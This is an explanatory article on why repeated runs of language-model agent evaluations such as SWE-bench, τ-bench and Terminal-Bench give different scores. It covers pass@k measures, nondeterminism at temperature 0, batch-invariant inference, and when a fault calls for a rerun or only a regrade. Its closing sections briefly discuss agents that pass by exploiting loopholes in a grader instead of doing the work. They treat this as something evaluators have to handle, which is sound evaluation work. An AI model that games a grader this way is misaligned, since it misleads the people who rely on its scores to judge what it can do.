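# Reproducibility and Clean Reruns in Evaluations of Language-Model Agents: What a Rerun Can and Cannot Establish

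## What an agent evaluation is and what it means to run it again

An agent evaluation is a test in which a language model uses tools such as a command line or a web browser to work through a set of tasks, and a grader decides which tasks the model completed. AI companies and outside researchers use these tests to compare models and to look for unwanted behaviour. A single percentage score is hard to interpret because the same model can pass a task on one try and fail it on the next with nothing changed, and because the tests have faults, such as an answer left where the model can find it or a grader that rejects correct work. Evaluators who discover a fault often fix it and run the test again, and then have to decide what they can conclude about the old result from the new one.

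### One task, from prompt to grade

Around 2010, a user of Django, a popular Python framework for building websites, asked its developers for a small change to Paginator, which splits a long list into pages. The user wanted to loop over the pages directly instead of going through a list of page numbers. One developer closed the ticket, *Paginator just implement the __iter__ function*, because the request was too uncommon to worry about. About nine years later, another developer reopened it because somebody had written the code.

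*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used test of software repair, consists of 2,294 tasks made from histories like this one in 12 open-source Python projects. Each task joins a reported issue to the fix that the project accepted and the tests that came with it. A candidate task qualified only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed after it. The model receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to produce a patch, a file that lists the lines to change.

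Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, gave the Django task to Qwen3-32B, a medium-sized model that anyone can download. A program called the *harness* sets up the task, starts the agent, records what happens and calls the grader. The model only produces text, so it acts through a *scaffold*, here a minimal program called nano-agent. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and the issue, reads the reply, executes any command in it, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The model and scaffold together make up the *agent*. The agent's *environment* is the files, the shell and whatever else it acts on.

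In one attempt, the model's first command was a text search in the correct file, `django/core/paginator.py`, but the model then inserted the new method in the wrong place, which broke the Python syntax. In another attempt, the first command searched the whole directory `django/core/`, and the model looked at more of the surrounding code and put the method in the right place. The two attempts were identical for their first 93 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes). They differed at the 94th, where one continued with "search for the Paginator class" and the other with "check the Django source code". Both ran at temperature 0, where the model should always choose the most likely next token, so in theory its output should never vary.

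The *grader* in SWE-bench is code that applies the patch and runs the project's tests. Some of these tests failed before the original fix and passed after it, and the others (a median of 51 per task) check whether everything else still works. A test of this kind, in Debian's copy of Django's *tests.py*, builds a paginator over three items with two to a page, loops over it, and expects a page with the first two items followed by a page with the third. All the tests have to pass, so the attempt with broken syntax scored zero, with no credit for finding the right file, and the other scored one.

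Each try at a task is an *attempt*. Its *trajectory* is the full, ordered record of the model's outputs, the tool calls and the environment's responses. A *run* takes one agent through all the tasks once, normally with one attempt at each. On SWE-bench Verified, the 500-task subset that Bjarnason and colleagues used, a run yields 500 trajectories and one score, the percentage of tasks solved.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) fills these roles differently. Agents serve customers of an invented shop and an invented airline. A second language model plays the customer, so the environment, like the agent, varies from one attempt to the next. The grader compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one correct end state, and checks that the agent gave the customer the information asked for. Checking the end state matters because an agent's own account can be wrong. *Demystifying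 evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight. The outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

The vocabulary is not settled. Anthropic calls an attempt a "trial" and a scaffold an "agent harness", while *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) calls an attempt a "sample". *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) considers a system more agentic the more complex its environment is, the less supervision it needs and the more the model itself steers what happens next. A score belongs to the whole configuration, so running the same model with a new scaffold tests a new agent and does not repeat the first run.

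### Three ways to count success

If an agent can both pass and fail the same task, its ability to do that task is a probability of success rather than a yes or no, and evaluators can only estimate that probability from attempts. They commonly use three measures.

*Pass@1* is the probability that a single attempt succeeds. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k succeed. Pass@k suits work where somebody can check several candidate answers and keep a good one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) adopted it from earlier work on program synthesis. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred, so pass@k can be much higher than pass@1. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k for work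 such as customer service, where every customer needs the right outcome the first time.

Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at one task and succeeds in six. With n attempts, c successes, and C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things out of n, the standard estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

For k = 2 the formulas amount to counting pairs. Ten attempts form 45 different pairs. In 15 of them both attempts succeeded, in 24 exactly one did, and in 6 neither did. So:

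- pass@1 = 6/10 = 0.60
- pass@2 = (15 + 24)/45 = 0.87
- pass^2 = 15/45 = 0.33

The same ten attempts can support both "solves it 87% of the time" and "solves it 33% of the time", depending on whether the agent must succeed in at least one of two tries or in both.

Chen and colleagues show that estimating pass@2 from the square of the observed failure rate gives a biased result. If the observed success rate is 0.6, this method puts the probability of two failures in a row at 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and so pass@2 at 0.84. But the 0.6 is itself a noisy estimate, and squaring a noisy estimate gives too large a result on average. Squaring therefore puts pass@2 too low (0.84, where the pair count gives 0.87) and pass^2 too high (0.36, where the pair count gives 0.33). The pair count is right on average over many sets of ten attempts, though it may still be well off for any one set.

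For a whole benchmark, evaluators compute the measure for each task and average the results. Two agents with the same mean pass@1 can differ on the other two measures. An agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a mean pass@1 of 0.5, and so does an agent that solves each task half the time. Their mean pass^2 is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.25 for the second.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the *τ-bench* experiments, GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks on the first try, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8) if the agent had a 61% chance of solving each task on every try, and 61% if it had been perfectly consistent. Much of the first-try score therefore came from tasks the agent solved nearly every time, and much came from tasks where the outcome varied by chance.

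None of this is visible in a single run, because each task gets only a zero or a one, and a reliable success scores the same as a lucky one. Bjarnason and colleagues observe that most researchers still run the agent once per task and report the fraction solved as pass@1.

### What a repetition can ask

Suppose a team reports that an agent solved 60% of a benchmark. *Repeatability* is whether the same team would get 60% again with the same setup. *Reproducibility*, in the usage that now prevails, is whether another team would get 60% from the same materials, meaning the same tasks, scaffold, harness and settings. *Replicability* usually means whether the finding would hold in a setup that somebody else built from scratch.

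The last two words have a confusing history. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other teams have confirmed. Under its original 2016 scheme, preserved in *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), "replicated" meant that another team had obtained the result with the help of the authors' materials, and "reproduced" meant that it had done so without them. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the US National Academies, defined the words the other way round and pointed out that ACM's definitions contradicted usage in computational science, economics and clinical research. After discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, ACM swapped the two definitions for badges awarded from mid-May 2020, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains. A computing paper from 2018 may therefore say "replicated"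 where one from 2022 says "reproduced".

ACM and the National Academies now agree on which term is which, but they use different criteria to distinguish reproduction from replication. ACM considers who does the work and whose materials they use, while the National Academies consider whether the data are new. Under the National Academies' definitions, reproducing a result means recomputing it from the same input data with the same code, and a study that collects new data is a replication even if the same people do it in the same laboratory.

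The National Academies' distinction between reproducibility and replicability is hard to apply to agent evaluations because "data" could mean the benchmark's tasks or the agent's trajectories. If the data are the tasks, a second run with the same code is an attempt to reproduce the result. If they are the trajectories, only recomputing the score from the saved trajectories is an attempt to reproduce it, since every new call to the model collects new data. Both readings are defensible, so it is safer to say what stayed the same and what changed than to rely on either term.

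Both bodies agree that "the same result" need not mean the same number. ACM asks for agreement within a tolerance acceptable for the type of experiment, and the National Academies ask for consistency given the uncertainty in the system under study. Whether a second run's 58% agrees with a first run's 60% therefore depends on how much scores vary between runs of the same setup.

More repetition of one kind also cannot replace another kind. Milletarì and Kundu separate an agent's performance on a fixed benchmark from its performance on the wider population of tasks the benchmark is meant to represent. More attempts at the same tasks can make the estimate of the benchmark score as precise as needed, but they cannot reduce the uncertainty about tasks that were left out or correct an unrepresentative mix. Suppose an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one type of task and 80% of the time on another.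 If three quarters of real work is of the harder type, its true success rate is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 35%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of each, its expected score would be 50%, and a thousand runs would only make the estimate of that 50% more precise.

### The clean rerun and the two claims it may support

The repetitions described so far either keep the test unchanged or use a new one. An evaluator who has found a fault in a test wants to repeat it with only one thing changed. Anthropic's guide describes such a fault in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. A task may ask the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, while the grader's tests check for it at one particular path, so an agent can write a correct script and still fail. The obvious repair is to state the path in the instructions and run the agent again.

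A *clean rerun* is a new run after the evaluator has removed a known fault, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. This is a working term, not a standard one. A clean rerun differs from a repeatability test because the evaluator changes the setup on purpose, and from a replication because almost nothing else changes. Some faults need only a *regrade* (scoring the saved trajectories again) or a *replay* (executing the recorded actions again without calling the model).

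People ask clean reruns to support two different claims. One is about a cause: this fault produced that result. The other is about a ranking: model A is better than model B. They are easy to run together, because both take the form of a difference between two percentages. Some invented numbers help to keep them apart:

| | Test with the fault | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 54% |
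| Model B | 55% | not run |

The claim about a cause compares the two cells in A's row, which give the same agent's scores on different tests. If only the fault changed, and if 8 points is more than chance would produce, then the fault had been raising A's score. (Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the best and worst of ten identical runs, so a fall of 3 points would prove little.) The claim about a ranking has to compare cells in the same column, and B's cell in the corrected-test column is empty. A's 54% and B's 55% don't show that B is better, because B took the faulty test, and the same fault may have helped B more than A, or less, or not at all.

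The two claims can be confused in practice. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, an article from a company that sells evaluation software, describes a newer model that appeared to improve on an older one at a task involving database queries. The newer model tended to add LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a query returns, and this happened to keep it from triggering a defect in the harness. After an Anthropic engineer fixed the harness, much of the improvement disappeared. That is good evidence that the defect caused much of the gap. Whether the newer model is better at the task depends on the remaining gap, which is smaller and so more likely to arise by chance.

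The two claims also differ in scope. "The missing file path caused these failures" is about one test and can be true even if that test is a poor sample of real work. "Model A is better than model B" nearly always means better at a kind of work, including tasks outside the benchmark, so the evidence for it depends as much on the choice of tasks as on the number of runs.

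## Why two identical runs give different scores

An 8-point fall after a repair means little unless one knows how much the score varies between identical runs. Some causes of this variation average out over repeated runs and some don't, so it helps to know which are present. In *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why agents vary, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) sort the causes by where they enter, from the model's choice of words to the servers, the tools and whatever the tools access.

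### The random choice of tokens

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. A separate program, the decoder, then picks one token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, each of which starts a different action. The model's scores translate into a 64% probability of looking up the order, 20% of escalating the case, 14% of asking a question and 2% of denying the request. The decoder lays these probabilities end to end as segments of a line from 0 to 1, draws a pseudo-random number, and picks the token whose segment contains that number. The agent looks up the order if the draw is 0.60 and escalates the case if it is 0.70. Two runs of this agent would take different actions at this step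 53% of the time.

The *temperature* setting divides the scores before the formula turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely action rises from 64% to 87%, and two runs would differ only 24% of the time. At 0, the decoder always takes the most likely token. This is called greedy decoding, and many researchers rely on it to justify a single run. However, it is not always available. The reasoning models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), which write out long chains of working before they answer, have no temperature setting users can change.

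### Why temperature 0 still varies

Computers round numbers, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds back to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s together first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. BF16, a number format widely used for language models, keeps between two and three decimal digits, and a token's score comes from very long sums.

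*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the calculations that produce a token almost never depend on which core of a graphics processor (GPU) finishes first. The same matrix multiplication, repeated a thousand times on a GPU, gives exactly the same result each time. The article therefore rejects what was the usual explanation for why the order of calculations differs between two runs on the same machine, which was that the GPU's many cores work in parallel and finish in an unpredictable order.

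The *batch*, the set of requests a server processes together, changes between runs. The server's low-level routines, called kernels, divide up the additions differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. One user's output therefore depends on how many requests other people were sending at the time. The server would give the same answers to the same full batch, but no single user can see or control what is in it.

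In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much this can matter by running four small models with greedy decoding on 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations, equivalent to fewer than three of the competition's 30 questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was 1.04 points. With FP32, which uses twice as many bits per number, the standard deviations fell to 0 and 0.12 points. The researchers attributed the changing order to the timing of parallel threads, an explanation that Thinking Machines Lab rejects. But they varied the hardware and the batch size, so their measurements fit either account.

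Rounding changes the output only where two tokens are nearly tied. In one pair of answers Yuan and colleagues examined, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run. In the second run, "have" was ahead, 46.65% to 46.64%. Most long outputs contain such a near-tie. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and Zhou (2026) switched six models between BF16 and another 16-bit format on identical hardware, and between 49% and 100% of prompts produced a different output.

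### Batch-invariant inference

Thinking Machines Lab's remedy is to perform each request's additions in the same order, whatever else the server is doing. Matrix multiplication then uses one kernel configuration for every batch size, even where another would be faster. In attention, the step in which the model relates a new token to the earlier ones, ordinary software splits the earlier tokens into however many parts will keep the GPU busy, for example 1,000 tokens into four parts of 250. The batch-invariant version fixes the size of the parts and varies their number, so 1,000 tokens always become three parts of 256 and one of 232.

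To test its batch-invariant kernels, the company asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. With ordinary kernels, the model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 responses were identical.

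Deterministic inference is slower. A test load that took 26 seconds with the default software took 55 seconds in the first deterministic version and 42 after an improvement to the attention kernel. On a shared server, one deterministic request can slow all the others. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a batch of eleven requests whose total throughput fell by 56% because one of them required deterministic output. Newer designs recover part of the lost speed. *CoRun* (2026), which controls the shapes of the calculations without making every kernel batch-invariant, reports 15% to 324% higher throughput than batch-invariant inference.

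Within a year of the article, vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for serving models, had deterministic modes. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested them by checking whether the model's raw scores matched bit for bit. Besides varying the batch size, a server may process a long prompt in pieces or reuse calculations saved from an earlier request. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's deterministic mode matched in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, all four deterministic configurations tested showed mismatches under every kind of variation. Switching on a deterministic mode therefore doesn't guarantee identical raw scores. A mismatch in the scores need not change any token, so these results don't show how often the text would differ. Qin and colleagues' own engine, for which they supply a machine-checked proof, matched in all 5,488 comparisons.

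Even a perfectly deterministic kernel gives identical results only on a fixed machine with fixed software, since a different GPU or library version may add numbers in a different order. An evaluator who calls a model through a company's service usually can't choose how that service does its arithmetic. An agent's trajectory also includes replies from its environment, which can vary even when the model's arithmetic does not.

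### Tools, simulated users and changing models

An agent that searches the web may find a page that has changed since the previous run. A database row may have a new value, or a request to an outside service may time out. Machine load is a less obvious cause of different scores, since a command with a 30-second limit may finish on an idle machine and fail on a busy one. Hydari and Iqbal recommend using snapshots or recorded tool outputs where the test allows them. Recordings work only while the agent makes the same requests that were recorded, and an agent that takes a new path will soon make different ones.

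Limits on time or tokens also turn harmless variation into failures. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) repeated each task ten times on the same code, and the attempt that read the most tokens typically read about 2.5 times as many as the one that read the fewest. A token limit set between the two would stop some attempts and let others finish.

The simulated customers in tests such as τ-bench vary for the same reasons as the agent. *VitaBench* (2025), another benchmark with simulated users, ran at temperature 0, and small differences still grew over several turns into different conversations. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same GPT-5.5 agent earned a mean reward between 0.644 and 0.796 depending on which model played the user. That range comes from deliberately changing the user model, so it is not run-to-run noise. A second comparison in the paper is closer to run-to-run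 noise because it keeps the user model fixed. It found that agents' pass rate was 52 percentage points lower in conversations where the simulated user strayed from its assigned goal. Some of that gap may arise because harder conversations lead both sides astray, but an agent can evidently fail a task because the simulated user strayed.

When the grader is also a language model, it adds some noise to the scores, though perhaps not much. In *PLE* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same work twice and reached the same verdict on 98.7% of the items.

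The company that runs a hosted model can also change it without changing its name. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) distinguishes *version drift* from *product drift*. In version drift, the model stays the same but the provider alters how it is delivered, for example by changing its safety filters or default settings. In product drift, the provider removes the model or sends requests for it to another one. In both cases the evaluator uses the same model name, and nothing in the response reveals the change. In the best-known evidence, researchers queried GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in March and June 2023 and found large differences in how they handled mathematics, sensitive questions and code. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that a published evaluation may therefore describe a system that the company no longer serves.

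Averaging ten runs from one afternoon reduces sampling noise, but it doesn't correct for a change of model, which shifts all later runs in the same direction. Those ten runs also can't show how far the score might move by next month, when the rerun often happens.

### Ten runs of the same agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much all this changes a benchmark score. They used three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding; and Devstral-2, a coding model about four times as large. They ran each model in two scaffolds, their own nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE's developers had used to train it. In each scaffold, they ran the model at temperature 0 and at the temperature its developers recommend. They ran each of the twelve resulting configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified,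 producing 60,000 trajectories with 1.88 million tool calls.

The table gives the mean percentage of tasks solved, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Agent | Recommended temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 (0.7) | 16.4 (1.2) |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 (1.4) | 22.3 (1.8) |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 (1.0) | 20.4 (1.0) |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 (1.5) | 19.2 (1.5) |
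| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 (1.1) | 63.8 (1.6) |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 (1.5) | 35.4 (1.7) |

The best and worst of the ten runs for each configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. For example, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym at its recommended temperature scored between 21.4% and 26.4%. A developer who ran it once before a change and once after could report a gain of several points even if the change had no effect.

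Setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread of scores for any of the six agents, and the spread was larger for four of them. A standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the larger spreads are not safe evidence that temperature 0 makes scores noisier. But it clearly does not make them repeatable. DeepSWE-preview's score also fell by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other. An evaluator who sets the temperature to 0 for repeatability may therefore measure a considerably worse agent than the one people use.

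Total scores also vary much less than results on individual tasks. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In five attempts, the agent would therefore both pass and fail at least once on 37.4% of the tasks (52.9% minus 15.5%), or about 187 of the 500. Its total score moved by only about 1.5 points from run to run because chance passes largely offset chance failures. Devstral-2 in nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, but its results were still mixed on more than a quarter of the tasks.

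### How one token changes the outcome

Bjarnason and colleagues also looked for the first token where two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median was the 5th token at the recommended temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, it was the 9th and the 32nd. Greedy decoding (temperature 0) delays the first difference by a sentence or two in trajectories thousands of tokens long.

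In the Django task described earlier, the two attempts diverged at the 94th token, in the model's reasoning. The model had not yet called any tool, so the environment can't have been the cause. Temperature 0 rules out random sampling, and the researchers ran the model on their own machines, so no provider could have replaced it. The remaining explanation is variation in the arithmetic.

At that point the attempts differed only in phrasing. But each token the model generates depends on everything it has written so far, so the different phrasing changed the probabilities of later tokens, and the two attempts issued different first search commands. The searches returned different text, and each attempt continued from its own results, one to a working patch and the other to a syntax error.

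Hydari and Iqbal explain that an agent's run has two loops. Each token feeds into the next token, and each action feeds into the next action through the environment's reply. A chatbot has only the first loop for most of its answer, so a different token often produces only a different sentence. In an agent, a few different tokens can change a database query for active customers into one for active and pending customers.

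Where an agent looks first seems to matter particularly. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), in which agents diagnose bugs in distributed systems, compared three runs on each bug and found that a sizeable share of the runs began by reading different source files. When the evidence for a bug was weak, that early choice could determine which explanation the agent later tried to defend. Chance can also affect the final answer. *Divergent Paths* (2026) tested agents playing a doctor by keeping the whole consultation fixed and resampling only the final diagnosis ten times. The consultation mostly determined the outcome, but with weaker models the diagnosis was close to a coin flip in a substantial minority of cases.

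Most splits are harmless. Nearly all pairs of attempts diverge, yet Devstral-2 still solved about half of the tasks on all five attempts. There are many ways to write a correct patch. A split matters when one branch leads to a mistake the agent doesn't recover from.

### What a fixed seed does and doesn't do

A computer generates random numbers from a formula, and the *seed* is the formula's starting value. The same seed gives the same sequence of numbers, so random sampling can be exactly repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal explain that two copies of a model with the same weights, context, seed and arithmetic will choose the same first token, which gives them the same context for the second, and so on to the end. If a busy server changes the arithmetic or a web page changes the context, using the same seed no longer guarantees the same output.

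Even when a fixed seed makes a run exactly repeatable, the run is still one draw from everything the agent might have done, and it may be a lucky one. With one particular seed, Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym might score 26.4% every time, although its average is 23.9%. An evaluator could easily mistake ten identical scores for a precise measurement, but they would contain no more information about the agent's ability than one run does.

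Greedy decoding with batch-invariant kernels also gives only one path per task, and a trivial change to the instructions may produce a different one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found many models sensitive to the wording. Two agents given the same seed don't have equal luck either, because once their texts differ, the same random numbers are applied to different lists of candidate tokens.

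Fixed seeds are useful for debugging, when someone wants to reproduce a particular failure. To estimate how good an agent is, evaluators need several runs with different seeds. Yuan and colleagues similarly recommend sampling at a temperature above 0, running several times and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if only a single greedy run is feasible.

### Stronger agents and longer tasks

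Bjarnason and colleagues tested three mid-range open-weight models, well below the best agents of late 2026 in capability. They expected noise to grow with task length, because an early difference between runs would have more time to spread. Later measurements show a less simple pattern.

On *PLE*, where Claude Opus 5.5 worked for about an hour on an average task, three runs in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold scored 52.0%, 49.3% and 50.6%. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.3 to 1.8 points across seven scaffolds, no larger than on SWE-bench Verified with much weaker models. Results on single tasks varied far more. *EvoWeb* (2026) had agents extend a web application through ten successive requests, each building on the agent's earlier work, and scored them from 0 to 1. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5, 0.023 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.043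 for GPT 5.6 Luna, the weakest of the models run repeatedly. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the tenfold range suggests that some strong agents are steadier.

Other tests are much noisier. *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) evaluated one unchanged agent ten times on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. Scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points overall and almost 19 points on a typical game. The researchers recorded identical settings for every run but could not rule out hidden changes by the provider.

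*Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) reports 52 runs of each of six combinations of scaffold and open-weight model on a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. Scores within a typical combination had a standard deviation of 0.0107, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the averages of the best and worst combinations were only 0.0095 apart. Retraining delivered programs from scratch changed their scores by about 0.0002 at most, so almost all the variation came from differences in what the agents had written rather than from the scoring.

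How much identical runs differ may depend more on the kind of work than on its length. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve published machine-learning methods, with four runs on each of six problems. Gains from solid engineering, such as swapping in a stronger base model, appeared in nearly every run, while those that depended on a new idea varied more.

*Fork-and-Flush* (2026) offers a possible explanation for much of this. Results vary most on tasks at the edge of what the agent can do, because every run succeeds on tasks that are far too easy and fails on tasks that are far too hard. On this view, a stronger model's scores vary less on today's benchmark, but the variation returns when evaluators write harder tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran each task five times on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found a different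 pattern. On GAIA, a test of general assistants with three levels of difficulty, consistency mostly rose or fell steadily with difficulty, with no dip in the middle. However, its measure of consistency is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, so it does not test the same quantity. It also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a more capable model can attempt a task in more ways. Because the evidence is mixed, evaluators have to measure the noise for their own agent and benchmark rather than rely on a figure from another.

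## Which faults need a rerun and which need only new grading

Every new run adds noise, so an evaluator who finds a fault should first ask whether a new run is necessary. Suppose a grader wrongly rejected 15 correct solutions out of 500. If the evaluator corrects the grader and applies it to the saved work, the score rises by exactly 3 points. Running the agent again would cost more and, on average, should raise the score by the same 3 points. But if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, as DeepSWE-preview's did in R2E-Gym, the observed change could easily range from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 7.

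If a fault could have changed anything the agent saw or did, the evaluator has to run the agent again, because the saved trajectories only show how it behaves in a faulty test. A regrade is enough if the fault arose after the agent had finished and affected only the verdict. The evaluator needs the final state of the files or database to regrade, however. If that state is gone but the harness logged the agent's actions, the evaluator can replay them in a fresh environment to rebuild the state and then grade it.

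CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, needed two of these remedies within days. The team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public comparison of agents, had reported a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the team's own scaffold. The team explains in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025) that the researcher Nicholas Carlini found the model did much better in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold. Changing the scaffold changes the agent, so the new score, 78%, required new runs.

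Carlini had also found grading errors. The grader accepted numerical answers within a range calculated from three runs by the benchmark's makers. When those runs agreed exactly, the range had zero width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other tasks had more than one valid reading, but the grader accepted only one. The team regraded eight tasks by hand and dropped a ninth because its dataset had disappeared from the web. The score rose to 95% with no further runs. Because the team checked Opus 4.5's answers, the 95% is not comparable with other models' scores from the old grader.

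When a task's instructions and grader don't match, evaluators can often fix either one, and their choice determines whether they need a rerun or only a regrade. In the Terminal-Bench task with the missing file path, adding the path to the instructions changes what the agent sees, so the agent has to run again. If the evaluator instead makes the grader accept the script wherever the agent saved it, a regrade is enough, provided the harness kept the script.

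### Terminal-Bench's version numbers

Software developers often number releases x.y.z, so that users can see how disruptive an update is. Terminal-Bench adopted this convention with version 4.0 and tied each number to a remedy:

- A change in x means rerun. It covers new tasks, corrected instructions, and changes to the data, tools, time or memory available to the agent.
- A change in y means regrade. Examples are loosening a grader that was too strict, closing a loophole that let agents pass without doing the work, and adjusting a model that acts as judge.
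- A change in z means reuse the old results. Examples are new documentation and repairs to an unreliable reference solution.

The update from 3.0 fixed 19 tasks, removed 8 and gave every task the same eight-hour time limit. The maintainers called it 4.0 rather than 3.1 mainly because it changed the resources and the set of tasks. The new time limit alone would have required a rerun, because a saved trajectory can't show whether an agent that ran out of time under the old limit would have finished under the new one.

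An earlier update, Terminal-Bench (2026) 2.1, also contained changes that would now count as x. Eight tasks had lacked the resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. The instructions for another task specified a PostgreSQL query, but its tests required Spark SQL, a different SQL dialect. Buchanan, Linderman and Re report in *Benchmarks as Software* that 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had defects. With the fixes, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their ranking hardly changed.

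The rule applies to each task separately. Terminal-Bench's *Continuous Benchmarks* explains that moving a leaderboard to a new version requires rerunning only the tasks with x changes and regrading only those with y changes, while all other results carry over. This saves a great deal of money, but an updated score may combine attempts made months apart. If the agent uses a hosted model that the provider changed between those attempts, the score mixes results from two different models.

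Terminal-Bench lets evaluators reuse results after pinning a dependency, which means making the task download a set version of some outside software instead of the latest one. This is safe only if the earlier attempts used the version that is now pinned. Otherwise, the agents worked in different environments, and the old results are not comparable with new ones.

### When the agent can see the verdict

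The version rule mostly depends on which part of the test the maintainers change. That usually gives the right remedy, but it can fail when the agent can read the grader's error messages. Suppose an agent working on the database task had been able to run the tests. It might have written a correct PostgreSQL query, read that the tests expected Spark SQL, and rewritten its answer to match. If the maintainers then corrected the tests, the rule would call for a regrade because the grader changed. But the regrade would fail the agent for an answer it would not have given without the fault, so the agent would have to run again.

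Terminal-Bench guards against part of this problem by counting a grader change as minor only if the agent and the grader run in separate containers, which are isolated environments with their own files. The agent then can't read or run the tests, but a harness can still pass the grader's verdict to the agent during the run.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute, has an option that does this. By default an agent may submit one answer. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* documentation explains that an evaluator can allow several, in which case the task's own scorer checks each submission during the attempt, and an agent that was wrong can try again. Whether a faulty scorer then makes a rerun necessary depends on the direction of its error:

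- If it rejected a correct answer, the log is enough. All the earlier submissions really were wrong, so with a sound scorer the attempt would have gone the same way up to the correct answer and ended there as a success.
- If it accepted a wrong answer, the attempt ended too early. The agent should have had another try, and only a new run can show how it would have used it.

The directions are reversed when an agent has to pass one stage to reach the next. In Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, a task's author can set a minimum grade for a step, and the attempt stops if the agent falls below it, as Harbor's *Multi-step Tasks* describes. An undeserved fail then cuts the attempt short, and the evaluator has to run it again. After an undeserved pass, the evaluator can discard the later steps and recalculate the score.

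When an agent passes by exploiting a loophole in the grader, whether a regrade is enough depends on whether the agent could tell that the trick had worked. If it couldn't, it would have done the same under a stricter grader, so a regrade gives the right result. If it could run the grader and saw that it had passed, it had no reason to continue. A regrade then removes the undeserved pass but doesn't show whether the agent would have solved the task properly after seeing the trick fail.

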